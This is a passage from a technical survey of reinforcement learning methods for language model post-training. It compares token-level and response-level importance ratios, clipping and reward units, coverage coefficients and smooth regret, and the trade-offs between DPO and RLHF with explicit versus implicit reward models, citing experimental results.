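The researchers tested CTPO on competition mathematics with a Python tool. With Qwen3-4B, CTPO averaged 51.4%, compared with 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With Qwen3-14B, CTPO averaged 58.8%, GSPO 55.5% and GRPO 54.6%. CTPO's clipping limits also widen with √t. When the researchers held the limits constant, the 14B model's score fell to 55.7%, almost the same as GSPO's, so most of CTPO's gain over GSPO on that model came from widening the limits.

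### Token weights with a decision about the whole response

FlashREINFORCE weights each token by its own ratio but keeps or discards each response as a whole. It measures how much the model's probability of each token has changed since the response was written, and discards the response if the average change across its tokens is above a threshold.

Hu and colleagues compared discarding whole responses with discarding individual tokens, using the same measure and threshold, on the older Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training stayed stable for 2,160 updates when they discarded whole responses. When they discarded individual tokens, accuracy on the AMC23 competition reached 51.9% and then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237. They attribute the drop to discarded tokens remaining in the context of all later tokens, which still contribute to the update.

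The benefit of the filter can take a long time to appear. In one comparison, a 1.5B reasoning model was trained on responses about four updates old. After about 4,000 updates, its accuracy on two AIME competitions was 30.8% with the filter and 30.7% without it. After about 5,900 updates, it was 33.7% with the filter and 30.6% without it. Many comparisons of training methods stop long before 5,900 updates.

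With fresher responses, token-level training may not need such a filter. In the December paper from the Qwen team, Zheng and colleagues trained a 30B mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they made one update per batch, plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method and scored highest. The ratios then corrected only for differences between the software that generated the responses and the software that trained the model, but training soon collapsed without them. With two or more updates per batch, the method also needed clipping and routing replay, which makes the model reuse the sub-networks it chose earlier for each token. This suggests that token ratios can work with mixture-of-experts models if the training method addresses the cause of the jumps.

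The two groups disagree about whether to divide each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that doing so lowered the scores, as one would expect if it breaks the first-order approximation. Hu and colleagues found that they needed the division. When they removed it, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates.

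The difference in baselines may explain part of this. FlashREINFORCE samples one response per prompt and compares its reward with the average over many different prompts. Failed responses tend to be longer, so if every token counts equally, the penalties outweigh the rewards. Zheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and compared them with each other. Responses to the same prompt are more likely to have similar lengths.

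### Rewards for segments

The experiments so far gave each response a single reward. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, varied the unit of reward itself. They start a new segment wherever the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the rest of a phrase is easier to predict than its beginning. A reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores has to predict which of two responses people preferred. They then trained language models with PPO, using rewards for different units. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks with AI judges, where the AlpacaEval 2 figures include a correction for length:

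| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 25.1% | 30.4% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 23.8% | 26.0% |

Segment rewards did best throughout, but these are 2024 models, and the other units didn't rank consistently. A finer unit doesn't always help, since token rewards did worse than whole-response rewards for Phi-3-mini on Arena-Hard.

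The result also depends heavily on how the rewards are rescaled. Yin and colleagues rescaled each segment's reward according to its position in the response. With three simpler treatments, Phi-3-mini's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 17% to 20%, compared with 27.1% for whole-response rewards. The model's action was still to choose one token at a time, and Yin and colleagues divided each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. The experiment supports scoring text in meaningful pieces, if a reward model can learn such scores from comparisons of whole responses.

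### A reasoning trace as one action

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) went in the opposite direction and made PPO more like a bandit algorithm. Its critic takes only the prompt as input and predicts the chance V(x) that the model will solve the problem. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, R − V(x). V(x) replaces GRPO's group mean as the baseline, so SPPO needs one response per prompt instead of eight.

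They trained two reasoning models from early 2025 and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is small, but Wang and colleagues report that it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. A critic with 1.5 billion parameters also worked for the 7B model, with a slightly higher score of 58.6. Predicting whether a model will solve a problem seems much easier than solving it.

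Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to its token-level description of the task. In their experiments, the critic's values for right and wrong solutions differed only near the end of the solution. But with the settings they used, PPO's advantage for a token is R − V(s_t), which differs from SPPO's only in the baseline. On fresh samples, both methods therefore have the same average gradient, however inaccurate the critic is. PPO's poor results more likely come from noise or from reusing old samples. A critic whose values dropped when a mistake appeared in the middle of a solution might make PPO outperform SPPO.

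### Which unit works best

SPPO still uses a separate ratio for each token, so even this explicitly bandit-like method isn't a bandit algorithm in every respect. The "unit of action" is really several separate choices:

| Method | Advantage | Importance ratio | Clipping or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | token | token |
| GRPO, SPPO | response | token | token |
| CTPO | response | tokens so far | token |
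| GSPO | response | response, length-normalized | response |
| FSPO | response | response | response |
| FlashREINFORCE | response | token | response |

The best unit for computing the advantage seems to depend on the reward. When a program checks only the final answer, one advantage per response has worked at least as well as a learned critic's token-level estimates. Scoring segments has helped when the reward comes from people's preferences, though the evidence comes only from older models.

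The age and length of the responses matter more than the type of reward when choosing the unit for the ratio and the clipping. If the model has hardly changed since it generated the responses, token ratios are accurate enough and much less noisy than whole-response ratios. As responses get older or longer, the evidence favours checking how far the probability of the whole response has shifted, with a threshold that treats short and long responses alike. If a bandit's actions are whole responses, the exact weight is the full whole-response ratio. FSPO is the only method in the table that uses this ratio, and it has to limit it to control the noise.

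## The reference model as a distribution over actions

The ratio between a target policy and the reference model, which is similar to the importance ratio, measures how hard good responses are to find. An assumption about this ratio requires only that the reference model already writes good responses often enough for a learner to find them. It doesn't require a distance between texts or a list of features.

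### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient of a target policy π is

C(π) = the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), over all prompts x and responses y.

The number of possible responses doesn't appear in this definition. A correct answer may have 10^20 possible wordings, each extremely improbable, but their total probability is what matters for a learner that needs only one.

The usual target is π*, the best policy under the KL penalty. Suppose a program gives correct responses a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the reference model is correct with probability p. Then π* multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is also the coverage coefficient:

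C(π*) = e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

For p = 0.001, this gives:

| β | Coverage coefficient | Success rate of π* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 957 | 95.7% |
| 0.2 | 129 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.7% |

The coefficient can be low even when π* rarely succeeds. At β = 0.5 it is only 7.3, because the penalty keeps π* so close to the reference model that π* still fails more than 99% of the time. As noted earlier, π* can raise any probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β). If p is one in a billion and β is 0.1, the coefficient is about 22,000, and π* succeeds only about once in 45,000 attempts.

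The number of draws needed to find a correct response depends on p, not on β. The chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so when p = 0.001, a 95% chance of success requires about 3,000 draws.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage by the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of an optimal response. For each prompt, 1/p is the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response. A few prompts with very small p can dominate the average. If p is one in a billion for 1% of prompts, the average is at least 10 million, even if the model answers every other prompt correctly on the first draw.

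*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses a more forgiving measure, the coverage profile, which is the share of the target policy's responses whose probability ratio exceeds a limit M. The paper applies it to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the share is at most one half and N is at least 2M·log(1/ε), best-of-N falls short of the target's average reward by at most the share plus ε. For example, with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound requires N to be at least about 9,200. If 5% of the target's responses exceed the limit, the shortfall is then at most 0.06.

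### Smooth regret

Zhu and Mineiro put a similar ratio into the definition of regret. They start with a base distribution μ over actions and a number h between 0 and 1. For each context, the benchmark is the best distribution Q whose density relative to μ never exceeds 1/h. Smooth regret is the reward lost by comparison with this benchmark:

Σ_t [ (average reward of the best allowed Q for x_t) − r*(x_t, a_t) ].

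The best allowed Q keeps the top fraction h of μ and multiplies its probability by 1/h. With h = 0.001, the learner competes with the average reward of the best 0.1% of actions drawn from μ. A single high-reward action among 10^2500 hardly affects that average. But if the actions that earn 1 have a total probability of 0.001 under μ, the average is 1.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) defines regret against the best distribution in any chosen set. Ordinary regret is the special case where the set contains only distributions that each always pick a single action.

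Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm is called SmoothIGW, where IGW stands for "inverse gap weighting". They describe it in terms of losses, but with rewards each round goes as follows:

1. Fit a function f̂ to past rounds to predict the reward of any action in any context.
2. Find the action â with the highest predicted reward for the current context.
3. Draw one action a from the base distribution μ.
4. Take a with probability 1/(1 + hγ·(f̂(x, â) − f̂(x, a))), and otherwise take â.
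5. Observe the reward and update f̂.

The number γ determines how strongly the learner prefers â. If hγ is 50 and the drawn action looks 0.01 worse than â, the learner takes it 67% of the time. If it looks 0.5 worse, the learner takes it 4% of the time.

With a suitable γ, the smooth regret is at most

√(4T·Reg_Sq(T)/h).

Reg_Sq(T) is the total squared error of the learner's predictions minus that of the best function in the class the learner considers. For a finite class, Reg_Sq(T) grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. The bound contains 1/h in place of the number of actions. If Reg_Sq(T) is 20 and 1/h is 1,000, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 8 million rounds.

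The bound still assumes that the class contains the true reward function. If the same prompt came up every time, the learner could test a few thousand responses and repeat one that worked, but with new prompts, f̂ has to generalize. The base distribution makes good responses easier to find, but it doesn't help the learner recognise them.

One of Zhu and Mineiro's experiments used 10,025 entries to the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. They discarded the text and treated each caption as an arm, with readers' ratings as rewards. Under a uniform base distribution, the 54 best captions had a total probability of 0.54%, so a cap of 1/h = 186 was enough to compete with the best. Over 100,000 rounds, their method did as well as the best earlier one. It needed no measure of similarity between jokes, but people had written all the captions as real attempts to be funny, so even a uniform choice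 among them was a good base distribution.

Zhu and Mineiro also describe a case where their approach does badly. Suppose the reward is linear in known features and a single best action lies at right angles to all the others. A linear bandit algorithm can find that action quickly, but the smooth benchmark gives it little weight because it is rare.

### Using the reference model as the base distribution

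If we take μ to be the reference model, the cap becomes

Q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ 1/h,

so the allowed policies are exactly those with a coverage coefficient of at most 1/h. This is a reading of the two definitions, not a theorem from Zhu and Mineiro, who don't discuss language models. They also use one μ for every context, whereas the reference model's distribution depends on the prompt. But their proof bounds the loss separately for each context, so this shouldn't matter.

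On this reading, the learner is compared with the best fraction h of what the reference model would write. If 1/h is at least C(π*), then π* is one of the allowed policies, and the benchmark's reward is at least as high as that of π*. In the example with p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, 1/h must be at least 957 for this to hold.

SmoothIGW itself isn't practical for text, because step 2 searches for the best of 10^2500 responses. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (Rucker, Zhu and Mineiro, 2023) points out this problem and adds that the algorithm takes â so often that importance ratios relative to μ can become useless or undefined, which makes the data hard to reuse.

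The alternative algorithm, CappedIGW, draws actions from μ until it accepts one, without searching for â. The further an action's predicted reward falls below a threshold, the less likely the algorithm is to accept it. Finding a suitable threshold takes on the order of (1/h)·log(1/h) draws. For 1/h = 1,000, that is about 7,000 responses, ignoring constants, to choose a single response for rating. Generating that many might be practical for short answers but would take a great deal of compute for long reasoning traces.

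### Ratings and generated responses

Feedback from people is expensive, while generating another response is often cheap. Foster and colleagues count the two costs separately. They study linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β).

If the true reward is linear in φ with weights θ*, the optimal policy is π_θ*. The learner can't list all the responses or their features, so it has to use a sampling oracle, which returns one response and its features per request. A weak oracle samples only from the reference model, and a strong one can sample from any π_θ.

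Online DPO is a simple algorithm for this setting. It writes two responses with the current model, gets them rated, refits the model and repeats. It explores passively, since it gets ratings only for responses it would write anyway. In the worst case it needs at least about

min{C(π*), exp(R_max/β)}

ratings, where R_max is the range of the reward.

XPO, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), adds an exploration bonus to DPO's objective. For linear softmax policies, it needs on the order of d²/ε² ratings to get within ε of the optimum, even if the reference model almost never writes a good response. XPO's more general bound depends on coverability, the smallest coverage coefficient that any one distribution, not necessarily the reference model, could have for all the policies under consideration.

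XPO's bound is still large. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is about 1.7 billion ratings. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the lower bound for online DPO is at most about 22,000 ratings. Ignoring constants, that lower bound exceeds XPO's upper bound only when β is below about 0.05.

Nobody knows how to optimise XPO's objective in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that relies on the sampling oracle must generate about min{C(π*), exp(R_max/β)} responses, up to constants, including one in the exponent, unless it gets ratings for a fixed fraction of all possible responses. In their proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward, and π_θ is likely to generate it only if θ points in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can either search through exponentially many directions or sample from the reference model until it generates that response.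 Good features can therefore reduce the number of ratings needed, but they can't remove the need to generate many responses.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few ratings and whose computation depends on coverage only polynomially:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the reference model. Ask for ratings only if the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that the rated pairs cover poorly.
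2. Fit θ to all the ratings so far by least squares.
3. For a new prompt, draw one response from the reference model for comparison. Then draw more, and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(predicted advantage over the comparison/β). If the rated pairs from step 1 don't cover the difference in features, treat the predicted advantage as zero.
4. Get ratings for the accepted response and the comparison, and return to step 2.

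The number of pairs the learner submits for rating is only polynomial in d, however many it draws in step 1, so it can make up for poor coverage by generating more text. The rule in step 3 is cautious, like pessimism, and stops the learner from optimizing for rewards that it has only extrapolated.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of ratings is at most of order d²/(β·min{ε, β}), and the number of generated responses is at most of order C(π*)/β² times the square of that bound. For d = 4,096, β = ε = 0.1 and C(π*) = 957, the bounds are about 1.7 billion ratings and 3 × 10^23 responses. The result shows that only the number of responses has to depend on coverage, but nobody could run the algorithm at this scale. The finished policy also needs a lot of computation, since it has to sample on the order of C(π*) responses for each answer.

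### Coverage one token at a time

Because token ratios multiply, a target policy that doubles the probability of each of 50 tokens has a ratio of 2^50, or about 10^15, for the whole response. (With rewards between 0 and 1, this can happen only if β is below about 0.03.) Foster and colleagues show that a token-level version of SpannerSampling needs computation that depends polynomially on the largest ratio for any single next token, which here could be just 2, rather than on the ratio for the whole response.

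In return, they need the extra assumption that, at every position, the logarithm of the ratio between π* and π_ref is linear in known features, apart from a constant that is the same for every next token. A linear reward for the whole response doesn't guarantee this, because the ratio depends on the value Q. For a half-written proof, Q reflects the chance of finishing it correctly, so the features have to predict how the rest of the proof will go. The assumption seems quite strong for text, though Foster and colleagues consider it fairly minimal.

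The token-level coefficient isn't always smaller, either. In the earlier example about arsenic, π* made each true sentence 1.38 times as probable as the reference model did. But it made "safe" after "not" 1.76 times as probable, while making "not" less probable. The token-level coefficient takes the maximum over all beginnings, including those that π* makes less probable.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, instead use extra feedback to make the number of reward queries scale with the choices at each token rather than with the number of possible responses. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, and that fixed features separate the right next token from the wrong ones by some margin. If the base model assigns probability α to the correct response, a form of policy gradient raises this to 1 − ε using on the order of 1/α + 1/ε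 reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the margin. A model that guesses uniformly among 100,000 tokens at each of 500 positions has 1/α = 10^2500. If the learner can check its text after every token, the number of queries is proportional to the response length and, at worst, to the vocabulary size, and the product of these two is 50 million in this example.

### How often real models succeed

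On checkable tasks, letting a model try each problem many times gives an estimate of its coverage. Pass@N is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports Pass@N for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after GRPO training on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection, the base model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and had a Pass@1024 of 34.0%.

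The base model left 66% of BoxNet problems unsolved after 1,024 attempts at each, and its chance of solving a typical one of these in a single attempt is probably below 0.3%. If its chance were 3.8% on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them. Coverage therefore varies greatly even between problems of the same kind, and a single coefficient for all prompts mostly reflects the hardest ones.

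After training, the model's Pass@1 on BoxNet was 9.9% and its Pass@1024 was 51.0%, although it had trained only on mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) found a similar gain with a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. The starting model solved 85.7% of problems within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 88.2% within eight attempts and 96.3% within 256. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

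These results are consistent with the lower bounds because the bounds assume a single prompt, where a learner that never sees a success has nothing to learn from. In a network, success on easy prompts can also change the answers to hard ones. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in a small artificial world where a model has to learn to switch after its own failures. Whether the model learned to do so depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new behaviour, across all its training rules.

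Responses that look new after training may also be ones that the base model writes occasionally. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses per question from each model, across 240 questions, and found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) searched the base model's other samples for ten reasoning steps that a human reader had confirmed were missing from one failed solution by that model, and found nine of them.

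Small samples have the same limitation when used to estimate success rates. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers a problem that a model solves 5% of the time. There is a 66% chance that eight attempts will all fail, but at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

A more direct test is to change the base model's probabilities and see what happens to learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Models first fine-tuned towards the quotation learned it quickly, and models fine-tuned away from it never learned it. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned it after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which initially produced it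 about 0.5% of the time, did not learn it. These two models also differ in size and generation, so the comparison doesn't give a precise probability threshold for learning.

Clay and colleagues could teach a model to produce a quotation it almost never generated if they also gave partial credit based on edit distance. This made the reward smooth in edit distance by design, but most real rewards for text aren't smooth in this way.

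All these measurements rely on an automatic check. Nobody has a list of the best condolence letters or political summaries, so nobody can count how often the reference model writes one of them. *TailSFT* (2026) similarly notes that one can't compute the coverage profile without knowing the target distribution. When rewards are 0 or 1, it uses Pass@N with many attempts instead.

### How coverage changes during training

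Once training begins, the learner samples from its current policy, so coverage can improve or get worse. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that coverage improves for a form of online DPO that collects a batch of preferences in each round. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is in a region around π* where coverage is better. This makes the next batch more informative, and the process repeats in each later round.

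They measure coverage by how widely the responses' features vary under the two policies. This measure is never larger than the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller. Let C be its worst value within the allowed distance R of the target weights. To estimate the weights to within ε, a learner that only samples from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. The on-policy learner needs on the order of R²/ε² or C·log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 comparisons for the first learner and about 3,900 for the second. They leave out factors that depend on the number of features, and with 4,096 features those in the on-policy theorem alone exceed a billion. The first batch also has to grow with C, so the method doesn't help if the starting model practically never writes a good response.

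Kim and colleagues used older models in their experiments. With Llama-3-8B, from 2024, three rounds of on-policy DPO gave length-corrected win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. This fits the theory, but they didn't measure coverage.

Other training methods can reduce coverage. Cheng and colleagues found that Pass@1 usually rose while Pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. Huang and colleagues prove that basic policy gradient can cause an extreme loss of coverage, which they call coverage collapse.

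For example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and probability 1/6, and a decent response has a reward of 0.9 and probability 1/2. Many bad responses, each with a reward of 0, share the remaining 1/3. The average reward is 0.617. Policy gradient changes the logit of each response in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 1/6 · 0.383 = 0.064 for the best response and 1/2 · 0.283 = 0.142 for the decent one. The decent response's logit rises faster because the model writes that response more often. If the learner keeps following the exact gradient in small steps, the probability of the best response falls to about 1 in 420 before it recovers. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.90.

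In Huang and colleagues' construction, the starting model needs at most six draws on average to produce an optimal response. During training, this number grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the target accuracy, while the average reward keeps rising. The learner then needs exponentially many steps to recover. Best-of-N with 20 draws from the starting model would have found an optimal response with a probability of about 97%.

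A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The policy can get within ε of the best reward only if the penalty coefficient β is of order ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak takes effect only after coverage has collapsed.

Kim and colleagues get the opposite result because their learner refits the whole policy to the preferences in each round, and the fitting problem has a single optimum. Policy gradient instead increases the average reward in small steps, and the average reward can be nearly flat over long stretches. Sampling from the current model therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage by itself.

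Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong but resetting the reference model to the current policy after every round. If the learner solves each round exactly, its policy after t rounds is proportional to π_base·exp(t·r/β), so the best response becomes more probable with each round. In the example above with β = 1, the probability of the best response rises from 17% to 22% after one round and to 48% after ten.

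Learners can solve each round only approximately, but a weaker guarantee still holds. With 100 rounds, for at least 79% of prompts, the model's chance of writing an optimal response never falls below half its starting value. The proof requires each round to end very close to its exact solution, with a KL divergence from it below about 5 × 10^−8 if the starting model needs six draws on average. Some developers already reset the reference model during training, and Huang and colleagues name ProRL and DeepSeek as examples.

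## Which preference-learning guarantees carry over

A proof about preference learning applies to a language model only as far as text meets the proof's assumptions. The table compares four well-known guarantees with the findings in earlier sections.

| Guarantee | What the theorem assumes about actions | Does text meet the assumption? | What remains if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic offline learning | The true reward is linear in known features, and the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses | Nobody has identified such features, and nobody can measure how well data cover an unknown policy | The advice to distrust high scores for unfamiliar responses |
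| Online exploration | There are few separate arms, or the reward is linear in known features | There are far too many arms, and nobody knows the features | Ideas about which pairs of responses people should compare |
| Equivalence of reward and policy (DPO) | The policy can give every response any probability, or can at least represent the optimal policy | A network can't produce arbitrary probabilities, and nobody knows whether it can represent the optimal policy | A way to read a reward off any policy, but no assurance that DPO and RLHF produce the same model |
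| Best-of-N selection | Good responses aren't too rare under the reference model, and the score is the true reward | Often on checkable tasks, though prompts vary greatly; learned scores are only estimates | With a learned score, more samples help up to a point and then do harm |

A developer who chooses DPO over fitting a reward model and then training against it relies on the equivalence in the third row. In the rest of this section, "RLHF" means only that two-stage procedure.

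### A reward and its optimal policy

If a prompt has K possible responses and the learner keeps a separate number for each, a reward function is a list of K rewards and a policy is a list of K probabilities. The formula for the optimal policy converts the rewards into probabilities, and its inverse recovers the rewards up to a constant. This holds whether K is 3 or 10^2500, and whether or not similar responses earn similar rewards.

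When each response has its own number, though, comparing A with B gives the learner no information about C, in either form. To generalize, a network has to share parameters between responses, and then it can no longer represent every policy.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows how much this can matter with an example of three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first response more likely relative to the third, but it also makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely relative to the third.

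If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits them by setting βθ to about 1. With β = 1, the probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −1, which gives the best response a probability of 67% and raises the average reward to 2.42.

More data wouldn't help DPO, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons. DPO picks the reward that best predicts the comparisons, among those its policy can express, and gives more weight to pairs that people compare often. If nearly all the comparisons were between the second and third responses, DPO would set θ to about −2 and favour the best response. If its reward model is right, RLHF can't lower the average reward, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option.

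### When each method wins

RLHF has an advantage in this example because its reward model can represent the true reward, while the policy can't represent the optimum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work through the other cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization.

If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum, RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum, RLHF finds the best policy available, and DPO does no better and sometimes worse. DPO can still do worse when it collects new comparisons during training, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective resemble that of RLHF. If the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO reaches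 the optimum, whereas RLHF may train towards a faulty reward.

When both the reward model class and the policy class fall short, either method can perform better. If the two classes match, so that every reward the reward model can express corresponds to a policy the language model can express, the methods perform equally well. In that case, online DPO can outperform both.

It is hard to say which case describes a real model. As Shi and colleagues point out, InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter language model, so the reward model might be the weaker part. But judging a response may be easier than writing one, so a smaller network could be enough.

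### The same network as two reward models

Even when both methods can express the right answer, they may generalize differently from a limited number of comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by turning the same language models into two kinds of reward model, with the same training data and loss. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, computes its score by applying a linear layer to the network's internal vector for the whole response. An implicit reward model uses DPO's log-ratio as its score.

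They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024, and trained them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. To test for sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They also tested the models on mathematics and code. In a second experiment, they trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly:

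| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

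The explicit models did better than the implicit models on chat, both before and after rewording. Rewording reduced their accuracy more, but they started from a much higher level. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did better by almost 10 points. Razin and colleagues do not settle why.

Results on the RewardBench mathematics problems, which contribute to the third row and make up all of the fifth, call for some caution. The reWordBench study showed that the right and wrong answers to these problems always differ in format, so a model could do well or badly on them because it scores one format higher.

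### Why implicit models follow particular tokens

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by analysing a single training step. They hold the network's internal vectors fixed and let training change only the last layer. Suppose the step uses a comparison in which response y⁺ beat response y⁻. In the explicit model, the reward of some other response y to a prompt x′ then changes by

η·g·⟨h(x′, y), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩.

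Here h is the internal vector, η is the step size, and g is the probability that the model assigned to the wrong preference. The tokens matter only through h. If the network maps a paraphrase of y⁺ to nearly the same vector, the paraphrase's reward rises too.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from y and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the vectors for the text before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. When the training response is the preferred one, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are the same, and tends to be negative if they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

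For example, suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%. Training on a comparison in which "Yes" beat "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by a small amount s and lowers the logit of "No" by s. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the log-probability of "Yes" rises by about 0.8s, that of "No" falls by about 1.2s, and those of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by about 0.2s. The implicit reward of "Sure" therefore falls, even though "Sure" means the same as the preferred answer. Since "Sure" and "Nope" fall by the same amount, the update also gives the model no information about which of the two people would prefer.

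Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the internal vectors are fixed, the implicit reward model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than guessing, however long it trains. The explicit reward model can rank them correctly if their vectors separate good answers from bad ones in the same direction as in the training data. Each token has its own weights in the last layer of a language model, so an unseen token is much like an arm that a bandit learner has never pulled.

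With longer responses, training can affect two unseen texts differently and even reverse their ranking. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained small explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly on new statements. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, because training had lowered their reward for the reworded agreement relative to the reworded disagreement. The researchers trained the whole networks, so the effect isn't limited to the last layer.

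Two other possible causes of the gap are that an implicit reward depends on internal vectors from the middle of the response and that it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Neither explained the gap in tests with explicit models that used the intermediate vectors and implicit models that had no reference model.

DPO trains a language model as an implicit reward model, so it may inherit this reliance on particular tokens. However, the experiments measured how well models rank given responses, not the quality of the responses they write.

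### Judging without being able to write

Another proposed explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that an explicit model only has to recognise a good response, whereas an implicit model must also learn to write one, which is often harder.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in a large network. The researchers trained an older model, Pythia-1B, to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On new networks, the explicit version had an accuracy of 0.980 and the implicit version 0.993. When asked to write a route, the implicit version never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

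This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. To rank correct responses above incorrect ones by a margin of δ, the model needs to raise the total probability of the correct ones by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference model finds a correct route once in 10^20 attempts, the trained model can rank routes perfectly and still find a correct one only about twice in 10^16 attempts.

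The result shows that the need to generate text is not a general explanation for poor ranking. It also means that a low DPO loss is weak evidence that a model can write the responses it has learned to prefer. The model can write them only if the reference model already produces them often enough.

### How much data each method needs

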